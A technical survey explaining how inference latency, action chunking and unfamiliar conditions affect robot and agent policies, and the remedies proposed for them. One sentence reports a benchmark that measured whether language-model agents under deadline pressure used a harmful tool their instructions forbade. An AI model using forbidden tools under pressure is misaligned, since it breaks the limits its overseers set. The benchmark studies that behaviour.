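# Reliability of learned AI policies under time pressure and in unfamiliar conditions

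## What a learned policy is and why time and novelty matter to it

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. For example, an engineer might program a thermostat to switch the heating on below 19 degrees. A learned policy comes from training instead, and is usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Learned policies steer robot arms and self-driving cars. Language models that operate software as agents are also learned policies, which take in text and program output and produce the next command.

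The policy runs in a closed loop. Sensors capture an observation, the policy computes an action, motors or software carry it out, and the outcome changes what the sensors capture next. Robots typically run this loop at a fixed rate. At 20 actions a second, the control step (the interval at which the robot must issue an action) lasts 50 ms. Inference latency is the time from capturing an observation to having an action computed from it. Time matters because this latency can exceed the control step. With a latency of 150 ms, three control steps pass before the action is ready. Novelty also matters, because a network produces some output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and that output may look no different from any other.

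### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each action in each situation, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) defines an MDP as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ that gives the chance of each next state, and a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a probability distribution over actions, given the state. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state, a condition that delay breaks.

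Imitation learning needs no reward. People perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a recorder stores each observation with the action the person took. Training then adjusts the network until its output matches the recorded actions. The amount of data varies widely. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that one method learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations, while the general-purpose model $\pi_0$ used about 10,000 hours of robot data. Developers also combine the two approaches. RECAP, for example, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections, and on its hardest task it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Pure imitation is limited because the policy copies the pace of the demonstrations and has no examples to follow in situations that the demonstrators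 never met.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, so it already links the word "bowl" to what bowls look like, and fine-tune it on robot data. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 model with up to 55 billion parameters that produced one to three actions a second. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, produces about six, but robots need tens of commands a second.

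Action chunks bridge much of this gap. Each run of the policy produces a chunk, which is a sequence of future actions that the robot can execute while it waits for the next run to finish. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the number of actions in a chunk, $K$, from the number the robot executes before it switches to a newer chunk, $H$. With $K = 10$, $H = 5$ and 50 ms steps, a chunk covers half a second and the robot executes the first five actions. Chunks keep the motion consistent, but they also make the robot act on older observations. In this example, the fifth action starts 200 ms after the camera took the image it is based on, even if the computation takes no time. The average age of observations when the robot acts on them is called observation staleness.

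### The assumption that the world waits

Standard training treats the interaction between policy and environment as a turn-based game. The environment pauses while the policy computes, and the policy pauses until the environment has moved. This is true of chess, but for a robot it holds only inside a simulator, which stops the physics until the action arrives. A policy trained there can take ten milliseconds or ten minutes per action without affecting its score.

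The real-time protocol removes the pause. One step of it goes like this:

1. The environment is in some state, and the policy starts computing from it.
2. A fixed interval passes.
3. If an action is ready, the environment applies it. If none is ready, the environment applies a default action.
4. The environment moves to its next state either way.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games for language-model agents built on this protocol. The default action in Snake and in a game about crossing a busy road is to keep moving in the same direction, while in a cooking game it is to stand idle. No default is neutral. For example, a snake that keeps going straight eventually runs into something.

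Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, prove bounds on two separate kinds of loss under this protocol. Loss from inaction builds up while the default runs in place of a better action. If the policy computes one action at a time and needs longer than a step for each, this loss can persist however long the policy goes on learning. Loss from delay arises because each action is based on a state that is out of date by the time the action takes effect. The size of this loss depends on how unpredictable the environment is. It is zero in a fully deterministic environment, since the policy could in principle predict the state in which its action will take effect. Running more computers in parallel can remove the inaction but not the delay.

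Whether the game pauses while the model answers matters a great deal in practice, at least for small models. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on Snake and on Frogger, a road-crossing game, with the game pausing for each answer. They then let the game keep running while the model answered, and measured time in tokens, the word fragments that the model generates one by one. With an update every 50 tokens, the model lost at least 97% of the reward it had earned with an update every 400. At the fastest setting it scored 0.02 on Snake, while the same starting model trained on games that did not pause scored 0.55. Some of the drop probably occurred just because the model's answers were long. When the game pauses for each answer, a long answer earns as much reward as an equally good short one, so the policy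 learns nothing about the effects of delay.

### A delay of exactly one step

Ramstedt and Pal gave the real-time problem its simplest exact form. They allow the policy one step to compute, no more and no less. Picture a car at step $t$. The car is in state $s_t$, and the steering command $a_t$, which the policy computed during the previous step, is taking effect now. Meanwhile the policy is computing $a_{t+1}$. State and command then move on together, with probability

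$$\kappa(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The factor $p$ describes the physics of where the car goes under the command already in flight. The factor $\pi$ is the policy, whose input must now include $a_t$ as well as $s_t$, because two cars at the same spot and speed, one with a left turn in flight and the other with a right turn, will be in different places when the next command takes effect. The state alone no longer predicts the future, so the Markov condition fails unless the action in flight is added to the state.

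This pair $(s_t, a_t)$ can serve as the state of a new MDP in which each chosen action takes effect one step later. Ramstedt and Pal prove that a policy acting in turns in this new MDP behaves identically to the same policy acting in real time in the original. Any standard algorithm therefore still applies in principle, but in their experiments the widely used Soft Actor-Critic did worse after the change. A newly chosen action affects neither the current reward nor the next state, only what comes after, so the algorithm needs two updates to learn what it previously learned in one. A variant that accounts for this delay learned much faster on the real-time tasks.

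This physical constraint affects real hardware. *TriFinger* (2020), which describes an open-source robot for dexterous manipulation, points out that an action starting at the instant of an observation cannot depend on that observation. Real delays are often longer than one step. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) divides them into the time to deliver the observation, the time to compute and the time to deliver the action. If the delay is known and constant at $h$ steps, the same method works when the state includes the $h$ actions that have been chosen but not yet carried out. Over a wireless network the delay varies, so the policy has to choose each action without information about when it will take effect.

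### Three senses of time pressure

People use "time pressure" for at least three different problems, and evidence about one tells little about the others.

The real-time protocol captures the problem of slow computation. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) calculates the delay for the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$. One inference takes about 150 ms, so a 20 Hz robot that stops to compute stands still for three steps after every eight it executes, or 27% of the time. Pausing like this is called synchronous execution. In asynchronous execution, the robot continues with previously computed actions while it computes the next ones. A faster chip helps in both cases.

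People who steer robots remotely tend to move slowly and carefully, and the policy copies their speed, even on a faster chip. To finish the same job in half the time, the arm itself must move faster, and the rest of the machine may not keep up. Chen notes that the simulated robot's gripper needs 2 to 12 control steps to open or close, however fast the arm is moving.

A deadline stated in a model's input can change the model's behavior even if it has unlimited time to compute and the computer and motors stay the same. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents a task along with messages about a time limit and other stressors, and recorded whether the agents then used a harmful tool that their instructions warned against.

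### Rare, shifted and wholly new situations

"Unfamiliar" is an equally vague word. It can describe a situation that is rare in the training data. For example, an overturned lorry may appear four times in a million hours of a driving policy's training data. The policy has some examples to learn from, but training puts very little weight on handling them correctly.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use, and it can be subtle. If a car moves to a rainier city, each rainy image may resemble thousands in the training data, with only the proportion of such images changed. If someone moves a camera by a few centimetres, every image changes slightly. Yet Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

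In a wholly new situation, the object, task or event has no counterpart in training. Observations of it are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike those in the training data. How different an observation must be to count as OOD depends on the chosen threshold, and an OOD observation need not lead to failure. The alarm in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) had to account for unfamiliar cases in which the robot still succeeds.

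Time and novelty also interact. Schneider and colleagues kept one task out of training in each of two simple games. A version of their model that answered immediately, without reasoning, earned 28% less on the unseen tasks than on the familiar ones. Among the versions that reasoned first, the largest drop was 10%. Two held-out tasks are thin evidence, but the result fits the worry that short deadlines prevent extra thinking in unfamiliar situations, where it helps most.

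### Rules, learned reactions and deliberated choices

A system can respond to a fast event with a hand-written rule, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance". Staying still and repeating the last action are also hand-written rules, and many robots use them while waiting for a slow model's next output.

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) use a "reflex policy", a trained neural network that turns the current state of a game into a move in roughly two milliseconds, without planning. A reflex policy responds within one control step.

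A deliberated choice takes longer because the system compares possible futures before it acts. In the same work, a search procedure that simulates sequences of moves runs for one to four frames of the game, or up to about 440 ms at about 9 frames a second. While the search runs, the reflex policy supplies the moves. The reflex policy is the immediate output of a network that the search also uses to guide its simulations, so a reaction and a deliberated choice differ here in how much computation goes into them.

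The hand-written braking rule and the learned two-millisecond network are both automatic, since they respond without deliberation, but they fail for different reasons. An engineer can read the rule and see which cases its author left out, but nobody can read the network that way to find its weak spots, which lie wherever the training data was thin. A model can also write the rule. Wen, Ye and colleagues had a reasoning model write a short program that then played the game by itself. This helped in the road-crossing game, which has a simple algorithmic solution, but did worse than choosing moves directly in the other two games. A drilled response, such as emergency braking, is specified or rehearsed in advance and tied to a set condition, whereas a reflex policy has no fixed trigger and computes an answer to any input.

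### Reliability

Reliability is a probability that has meaning only under stated conditions. The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the "probability of failure-free software operation" over a specified time and in a specified environment, as cited in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, also defines reliability for a given interval and given conditions. It uses "robustness" to mean maintaining performance across a variety of circumstances. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability.

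The time interval matters because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If a policy gets each step right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and it can't recover from them, it completes a 50-step task 36% of the time.

The conditions matter because an average success rate can hide failures in rare situations. Suppose a delivery robot makes 10,000 trips. On 9,900 of them conditions are ordinary and it fails 0.5% of the time, which gives about 50 failures. On the other 100 something rare happens, such as a child running out, and it fails 60% of the time, which gives 60 failures. The overall success rate is 98.9%, but more than half of the failures come from 1% of the trips. If the developers halve the failure rate in ordinary conditions, the overall success rate rises to about 99.2%, but the robot still fails on 60% of the rare trips. If the robot then moves to a district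 where the rare event happens on one trip in ten, its overall success rate falls below 94%, even though the policy hasn't changed.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still get a good average score.

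Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such cases. A hundred trips drawn at random from the robot's normal work have a 37% chance of including no rare event. Staging the event helps, but after twenty staged trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still nearly 14%.

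## How the delay between seeing and acting causes failures

Slow computation can make a robot miss a moving object, such as a cup on a conveyor belt, because the object has left the spot where the camera saw it by the time the robot reaches. If the object is stationary, slow computation only delays the robot. Most robot benchmarks use stationary objects, so their scores don't reflect this effect. Wen and colleagues built VLALagBench to measure it.

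They took four tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop jobs, and moved each task's target around a closed loop at constant speed. The robot has to drop a package into a moving basket, place a bowl on a moving plate, grasp a bowl on a moving cabinet, or pull open a moving cabinet's drawer. They tested three VLAs ($\pi_{0.5}$, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2), each of which succeeds about 97% of the time in LIBERO's static scenes. The robot executed five 50 ms actions from each chunk. They varied latency from 0 to 250 ms and measured each success rate over 200 trials.

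When the target was almost still, even 200 ms of latency changed the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ by only a few percentage points. When the target moved at 0.1 m/s, 100 ms of latency cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% for placing the bowl, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% for grasping. The deadline moved back one step for every step the robot spent waiting, so these drops weren't simply due to running out of time.

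Motion lowers success even without latency. $\pi_{0.5}$ placed the bowl 93.5% of the time when the plate was almost still, but its undelayed success rate was 22 points lower when the plate moved at 0.1 m/s. All three VLAs learned these tasks from demonstrations with stationary objects, which might make them unusually fragile. However, latency also hurt DynamicVLA, a policy trained on moving objects. When Wen and colleagues tested it in a second simulator, 240 ms of latency lowered the speed at which half of its grasps failed from 0.080 to 0.047 m/s.

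On a real tabletop arm, MolmoAct2 succeeded in every trial with stationary objects. When a small bag moved at 0.02 m/s, it grasped the bag in three of five trials with a latency of 267 ms and in none of five with 467 ms. Five trials per setting are too few to measure the size of the effect, but its direction matches the simulations.

### Old observations and pauses

Latency causes failures in two ways. First, the target moves between the image and the action. To place the bowl successfully, the robot must set it down within 3 cm of the plate's center. At 0.1 m/s, the plate travels 2 cm in 200 ms, which is two-thirds of that margin. The basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide, so the same error matters much less.

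The other is that a robot under synchronous execution stops whenever it computes. The policies move the hand at a nearly constant speed however fast the target moves, so they don't make up for lost time. At 200 ms of latency, the pauses cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s average approach speed toward the basket by 34%, and the arm fell behind. The pauses also hurt performance at pulling open a moving drawer, because the gripper has to keep pace with the handle.

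How old the observations are depends on the schedule. As before, $H$ is the number of actions that the robot executes from each chunk. Let $L$ be the latency in control steps. Under synchronous execution, the first action starts $L$ steps after the image and the last one starts $L + H - 1$ steps after it. The average, which is the observation staleness, is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{H-1}{2} + L.$$

"Lazy" asynchronous execution starts the next computation when $L$ actions of the current chunk remain, so the new chunk arrives just as they run out. The robot skips the new chunk's first $L$ actions, whose time has passed, and executes the next $H$. The ages of the executed actions also run from $L$ to $L + H - 1$, so the average staleness is the same, but the robot doesn't pause.

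"Continuous" asynchronous execution starts a new computation as soon as the last one finishes. A new chunk arrives every $L$ steps, the robot executes $L$ actions from it, and their ages run from $L$ to $2L - 1$. The average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{3L-1}{2}.$$

With $H = 5$ and a latency of one step, staleness is 3 steps for synchronous and lazy execution but only 1 step for continuous execution. Even with no latency, a synchronous robot has a staleness of 2 steps because it executes five actions per image. At a latency of five steps, all three schedules have a staleness of 7 steps, so continuous execution loses its advantage. Continuous execution also needs more computing. At a latency of one step, it runs the policy 20 times a second, compared with about 3 times for synchronous execution.

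Synchronous and lazy execution use equally stale images, so comparing them isolates the effect of the pauses. On the basket task at 0.1 m/s with 200 ms of latency, switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 48.5% to 81.5%, so pauses had caused most of the loss. Fresher images helped more with placing the bowl. With the plate moving at 0.125 m/s, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 51.5% of the time under synchronous execution with no latency and 70.0% under continuous execution with 50 ms of latency. At 200 ms, neither asynchronous schedule reliably restored placing and grasping to their success rates without latency.

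### Treating latency as a faster target

Both kinds of damage make a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does. Wen and colleagues turned this into a model that predicts success from a few measurements. They first measure a curve $S_0(v)$, the success rate at each target speed $v$ under synchronous execution with no latency. To predict success under some other setup $X$, they read the same curve at a higher speed:

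$$S_X(v) \approx S_0(\lambda_X v), \qquad \lambda_X = 1 + a\left(\frac{\bar{s}_X}{\bar{s}_0} - 1\right) + \frac{b\,I_X}{H_X}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_0$ are the staleness with and without the latency, and $I_X$ is the number of steps the robot is idle for every $H_X$ actions. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how sensitive a given policy on a given task is to old observations and to pauses.

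Take $\pi_{0.5}$ placing the bowl under synchronous execution, with $H = 5$ and a latency of 100 ms, so $L = 2$. Staleness rises from $(5-1)/2 = 2$ steps to $2 + 2 = 4$. The robot stands idle for 2 steps in every 5 it executes. The fitted constants are $a = 0.33$ and $b = 0.32$, so

$$\lambda = 1 + 0.33 \times \left(\frac{4}{2} - 1\right) + \frac{0.32 \times 2}{5} \approx 1.46.$$

A plate moving at 0.1 m/s is then as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s would be without latency. The measured success rate of 40.5% fits this, since success without latency had already fallen to 51.5% at 0.125 m/s. This isn't an independent test, though, because $a$ and $b$ were fitted partly to the runs at 100 ms.

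The same calculation for the other tasks and schedules shows how differently they respond to 100 ms of latency:

| Task ($\pi_{0.5}$) | $a$ (old observations) | $b$ (pauses) | $\lambda$, synchronous | $\lambda$, lazy | $\lambda$, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop into basket | 0.04 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Place on plate | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.46 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| Grasp bowl | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
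| Open drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 1.53 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

To test the model, Wen and colleagues fitted it to runs at 0, 100 and 200 ms and predicted the success rates at 50, 150 and 250 ms. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 5.7 percentage points for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. The model fits well, since even an exactly correct model would have an error of about 4 points from chance variation across 200 trials.

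The model that treats latency as extra speed fits GR00T badly. On placing, the best fit has $a = -1.00$, which would mean that older images help. GR00T places the bowl only 56% of the time when a nearly stationary plate starts from a new position, and it does better on some fast plates than on slow ones, so the model can't describe this policy.

Actions that the policy plans further ahead also appear to be worse, even when the target hardly moves, and the model does not account for this. At a delay of 250 ms, the asynchronous schedules execute the sixth to tenth actions of each chunk, while the synchronous robot executes the first five. On the basket task with an almost stationary basket, asynchronous success fell from 93% to 76%, while synchronous success stayed at 91%. The model predicted almost no change for either.

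The model is mainly useful to someone deploying a robot for choosing a schedule. Wen and colleagues considered $\pi_{0.5}$ placing the bowl on a plate moving at 0.075 m/s, with four computing arrangements. With a fast graphics card nearby and 38 ms of latency, the model selected continuous execution, and the robot succeeded 95.0% of the time. With a distant cloud server and 218 ms of latency, it selected lazy execution, and the robot succeeded 41.5% of the time. In all four cases, the selected schedule matched the best measured option. Since the policy and task were the same throughout, a success rate for a moving target means little unless the latency is also given.

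### Joining one chunk to the next

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses but can cause abrupt movements when the robot switches from one chunk to the next. Suppose an arm can pass either above or below an obstacle. Its current chunk takes it above, but the next chunk, computed from a newer image, takes it below. Both plans are good, but the arm has already risen by the time the second one arrives, so switching makes it lurch downwards. Such accelerations are absent from the training data, so the policy may also handle what follows badly.

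Averaging the two plans, a method called temporal ensembling, can steer the arm toward the obstacle. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) tested this method in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, using a real two-armed robot with 100 ms of added latency. The arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

Their own method, real-time chunking, borrows from image editing. An inpainting program fills a hole in a picture so that the new part matches what surrounds it. Many VLAs generate a chunk in a similar way to image generators, by starting from random numbers and refining them into actions over several rounds (flow matching), so the same technique works on actions. With $K$ again standing for the number of actions in a chunk, the method goes like this:

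1. While the robot executes the current chunk, the policy starts on a new one from the latest image. The program estimates the latency $L$ as the longest of the recent ones.
2. It freezes the first $L$ actions of the new chunk at the values in the old chunk, because the robot will have executed those before the new chunk is ready.
3. Beyond these, the old chunk still has some unexecuted actions that overlap with the new one. The program pulls the new actions towards them, less and less strongly further into the future.
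4. The last $H$ actions have no counterpart in the old chunk, so the policy generates them freely.
5. In each round of refinement, the program estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and nudges the result to reduce the difference.

For an action at position $i$ in the overlap, counting from zero, the strength of the pull is

$$W_i = c_i\,\frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}, \qquad c_i = \frac{K-H-i}{K-H-L+1}.$$

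With $K = 16$, $H = 5$ and $L = 4$, the first four actions have a weight of 1. The weight then falls from 0.71 for the fifth action to 0.01 for the eleventh, and is 0 for the last five. The gradual decline matters because freezing only a few actions may still let the policy switch from one plan to the other. The method also needs chunks of at least $H + L$ actions, or the robot runs out of actions before the next chunk arrives.

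Black and colleagues tested real-time action chunking with $\pi_{0.5}$ on six real tasks, including striking a match to light a candle, plugging in a network cable, folding laundry and making a bed. The trials took 28 hours of robot time. *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) also describes the ordinary sources of latency. On a mobile robot, the model takes 97 ms, the network 21 ms, resizing the images 11 ms and everything else about 10 ms, totaling 139 ms.

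The researchers then added 100 or 200 ms of latency and measured throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken. Throughput fell steadily as latency rose under synchronous execution, but didn't change under real-time chunking, even with the full 200 ms added. The robot using real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner, even when the researchers didn't count the synchronous robot's pauses, so the pauses must have caused mistakes as well as waiting. Physical Intelligence attributes the mistakes to the training data, which contain no such pauses.

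This is strong evidence that real-time chunking prevents the problems caused by pauses and seams between action chunks. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of acting on old observations, because shirts, pillows and dishes stay where they are, and on every task except the candle the robot could retry until time ran out. The policy still plans from an image taken before the computation began, so a moving plate would still have moved by the time the robot acted.

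Real-time chunking also adds latency because the nudging in each round needs extra computation, which raised the model's time from 76 to 97 ms. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) moved this work into training. They picked a random delay for each training example, gave the network the correct actions for that many steps, and trained it to generate only the rest. The network learns to continue from the actions the robot is already committed to, so it needs no nudging after training.

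In simulation, this version did better than the original at delays of two steps or more and very slightly worse at shorter delays. On a real robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two versions had similar success and speed, with an average latency of 108 ms for the new version and 135 ms for the original. The new version loses the gradual pull on later actions, since the network receives only the frozen ones. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) puts a similar soft region back into the training.

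### Planning from where the robot will be

Delay costs nothing if the policy can predict the state in which its action will take effect, as Riemer and colleagues proved. A robot can't predict everything around it, but it can predict its own arm fairly well, because it already knows which actions it will execute while it computes. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, use this. If the arm is at position $s_1$ and two movements $a_1$ and $a_2$ remain before the new chunk takes over, the arm will then be at about

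$$s_3 = s_1 + a_1 + a_2.$$

VLASH gives the policy this future position along with the current camera image. The policy then plans from where the arm will be.

Existing VLAs made little use of the arm's position, so changing that input had too little effect. Tang and colleagues therefore added a fine-tuning step that pairs one image with the arm positions and correct actions from several later moments in the same demonstration. Since the image stays the same while the correct actions differ, the network has to use the position to get them right.

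They tested this in Kinetix, a simulator with fast two-dimensional tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. With a delay of four steps, VLASH succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for a robot that switched to each new chunk on arrival. They also had $\pi_{0.5}$ play table tennis against a person, with the arm running at double speed under every method. VLASH returned 11 of 20 serves, while synchronous execution, plain asynchronous execution and real-time chunking returned none.

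In table tennis, a robot's longest delay matters as well as its average delay. If the ball changes direction just after the camera takes an image, a synchronous robot must finish computing from that image, execute the whole chunk of actions and compute again before it can respond. This takes up to $D + 2\ell$, where $\ell$ is the inference latency and $D$ is the duration of the chunk. A robot that computes continuously needs at most $2\ell$. On one fast graphics card with a latency of 23 ms and chunks of half a second, the worst case falls from 546 to 46 ms. Most of this gain comes from continuous computation and fast inference, which other asynchronous methods can also use. VLASH adds a better estimate of the arm's state, but its image of the ball is just as old.

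### Correcting each action as it comes due

The methods so far leave a chunk alone once the robot starts executing it. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, instead adjust every action at the last moment. Their method, A2C2, adds a small network that runs at every control step. It takes the newest observation, the action that the large model planned for this step and the position of that action in the chunk, and outputs a correction $\Delta a$. The robot executes

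$$a^{\text{exec}} = a^{\text{base}} + \Delta a.$$

The planned action may rest on an image many steps old, but the correction uses the current one.

Training the small network requires no new demonstrations. The researchers run the trained large model on every moment of the existing demonstrations. For each moment, they collect the actions the model planned for it from earlier images, which range from one step old to many steps old. The small network learns to output the difference between each planned action and the one the demonstrator took, so it learns how the large model's errors grow with the age of the image.

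A2C2's correction network for the LIBERO tests has 32 million parameters, while the VLA it corrects has 450 million. When the robot executed 40 actions per chunk with a delay of 10 steps, the correction raised success from 64.4% to 84.2%. With no delay and 50 actions per chunk, it still raised success from 72.2% to 81.6%, because a robot that follows an old plan for 50 steps drifts from it even if the plan arrived without delay. In Kinetix tests with delay, A2C2 beat real-time chunking by up to 23 points.

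*VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes a similar method that needs less computation. A small module monitors execution and intervenes only when it detects drift.

### How the remedies compare

Each of these groups tested its own method, mostly with different software and different policies. In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) implemented all four methods in shared code and ran them side by side. Most earlier simulations had tested delays of no more than four steps, or 80 ms at 50 actions a second. Agouzoul estimates that a VLA has a delay of about two steps when it runs on a chip inside the robot, and about 13 when it runs on a distant server over a 4G connection.

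In Kinetix, A2C2 performed best at nearly every delay. With 16 actions per chunk and a delay of eight steps, it succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 40% for plain asynchronous execution. The training-time version of real-time chunking performed well even at delays longer than any it had trained on. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, the original version of real-time chunking did barely better than no remedy.

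The order changed on LIBERO, where the policy was SmolVLA, a small VLA with 50 actions per chunk:

| Method on LIBERO | Success, no delay | Success, 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | about 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | about 75% | about 20% |
| Training-time version (delays up to 8) | about 60% | about 25% |
| VLASH (delays up to 16) | 57–61% | about 56% |
| A2C2 | about 70% | about 58% |

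Real-time chunking ranked second-last in Kinetix. In this test, it ranked first when there was no delay but lost most of its success as the delay grew. The training-time version, which was steady in Kinetix, declined almost as much. A2C2 ranked first at delays of four steps or more.

VLASH's steady results here are an upper bound because it had information that a real robot wouldn't have. In LIBERO, the arm's state has nine numbers and its actions have seven, so the program can't add the actions to the state as VLASH requires. Agouzoul followed the original VLASH code and used the true future states from the recorded demonstrations. A similar shortcut made little difference in Kinetix, which is mildly reassuring, but Agouzoul doesn't regard it as conclusive.

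Agouzoul suggests that the order changed because the longer chunks on LIBERO increase the proportion of frozen actions to the rest. This is hard to follow, because a delay of eight steps freezes half of a 16-action chunk but less than a fifth of a 50-action one. The number of actions executed between plans seems a more likely cause. The LIBERO comparison nominally executes all 50 actions of a chunk, which favors a method that corrects every step. However, real-time chunking's settings list a minimum of 10 actions. If it did replan that often, this could explain much of its lead at zero delay. In tests by Sendai and colleagues, SmolVLA without any correction scored 81.8% on one group of LIBERO tasks when it replanned every 10 steps and 72.2% when it replanned every 50.

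The methods also differ in how much computing time they add. On an older graphics card, SmolVLA took 405 ms to generate a chunk. Real-time chunking added 65 ms, and its training-time version added nothing. Each A2C2 correction took 7 ms, short enough to fit inside a control step. Agouzoul recommends real-time chunking when retraining is impossible and delays are short, its training-time version when chunks are short, and A2C2 when chunks are long. This advice is based on simulations with a fixed delay and on settings copied from the original papers. Over a real network the delay varies, which probably favors the methods trained on a range of delays.

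### Taking the large model out of the loop

Another approach requires only part of the policy to be fast. Many VLAs have a large vision-language model that interprets the image and instruction, and a smaller action network that turns the result into movements. In the usual design, each new chunk of actions has to wait for both. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs them as separate programs. The action network has its own small image encoder, so it can combine a fresh image with the large model's latest interpretation, which is slightly out of date. The researchers train the two parts on images from different moments so that the action network learns to handle the mismatch.

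As the vision-language model grew from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, the ordinary synchronous version slowed from 9.7 to 4.1 updates a second, while DASH stayed at 20. DASH improved success in simulation by a modest 1 to 6 points. On a real humanoid robot, it picked up and placed an object in 23 of 24 attempts, compared with 16 of 24 for the synchronous version.

*RAVEL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split and also shortens the action network's work. It keeps a queue of partly refined future actions. At each control step it refines the whole queue by one round, releases the action at the front and adds a new unrefined one at the back, so a new image can influence the next action after a single round. For $\pi_{0.5}$, this cut the delay between an observation and the first available action from 273 to 93 ms.

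They then tested RAVEL on a benchmark of moving objects in which the simulator keeps running while the policy computes. RAVEL did best of the six methods they ran, but even with a policy trained on moving objects, it succeeded only 46.9% of the time. Several of the earlier methods did not improve on synchronous execution. The benchmark also varies the objects and their motion, so some of the failures would probably remain with no latency.

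*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) lists several other kinds of remedy, including varying how many actions the robot executes before replanning and representing actions in continuous time. Many of the remedies could be combined. For example, A2C2 leaves the large model unchanged, so a designer could add it to any of the others. Nobody has yet tested these combinations thoroughly.

### Learning by trial and error under delay

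All of these remedies help a policy that has learned from demonstrations. Delay causes a further problem when the robot also has to keep improving through its own attempts. Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to Act While Waiting*, using a method that leaves the VLA unchanged. The VLA turns random numbers into actions, so different starting numbers produce different chunks. A small network learns by reinforcement to choose starting numbers that lead to successful chunks.

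With asynchronous execution, the small network makes its choice before the robot has finished the previous chunk. The Markov condition fails here, as it does with Ramstedt and Pal's one-step delay. Zhu and colleagues' solution starts the same way, by giving the network the actions that the robot has yet to execute.

They also give the small network a second, later observation. The starting numbers aren't needed until the action part begins, after the vision-language part has finished. In $\pi_0$, the vision-language part takes about two-thirds of the computing time. The small network can therefore wait until that part is nearly done and use the new observation to choose the starting numbers, so it can still respond if something has moved in the meantime.

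Zhu and colleagues tried this on a real two-armed robot with $\pi_{0.5}$ and a latency of 10 steps, or about 170 ms. The tasks were plugging in a power connector, putting a shoe into a narrow bag and setting a bag in position. The starting policy succeeded about 40% of the time. After 100 to 125 attempts, the new method succeeded close to 100% of the time on all three tasks. The same reinforcement learning with real-time chunking but without the added information struggled to reach 80% on two of them in that time. Giving the policy the committed actions was enough for the connector and the shoe, but the bag-positioning task also required the later observation to reach a high success rate.

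They also prove a condition under which learning with delay can succeed. Take an ideal policy that chooses chunks of $K$ actions with no delay, and suppose that it had to choose each next chunk $L$ steps early, from the observation available then. Let $\omega_L$ be the most that a single early choice could cost it in expected reward. Then a policy learned under a delay of $L$ steps by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice, falls short of the ideal by at most

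$$\frac{\omega_L}{1-\gamma^{K-L}},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

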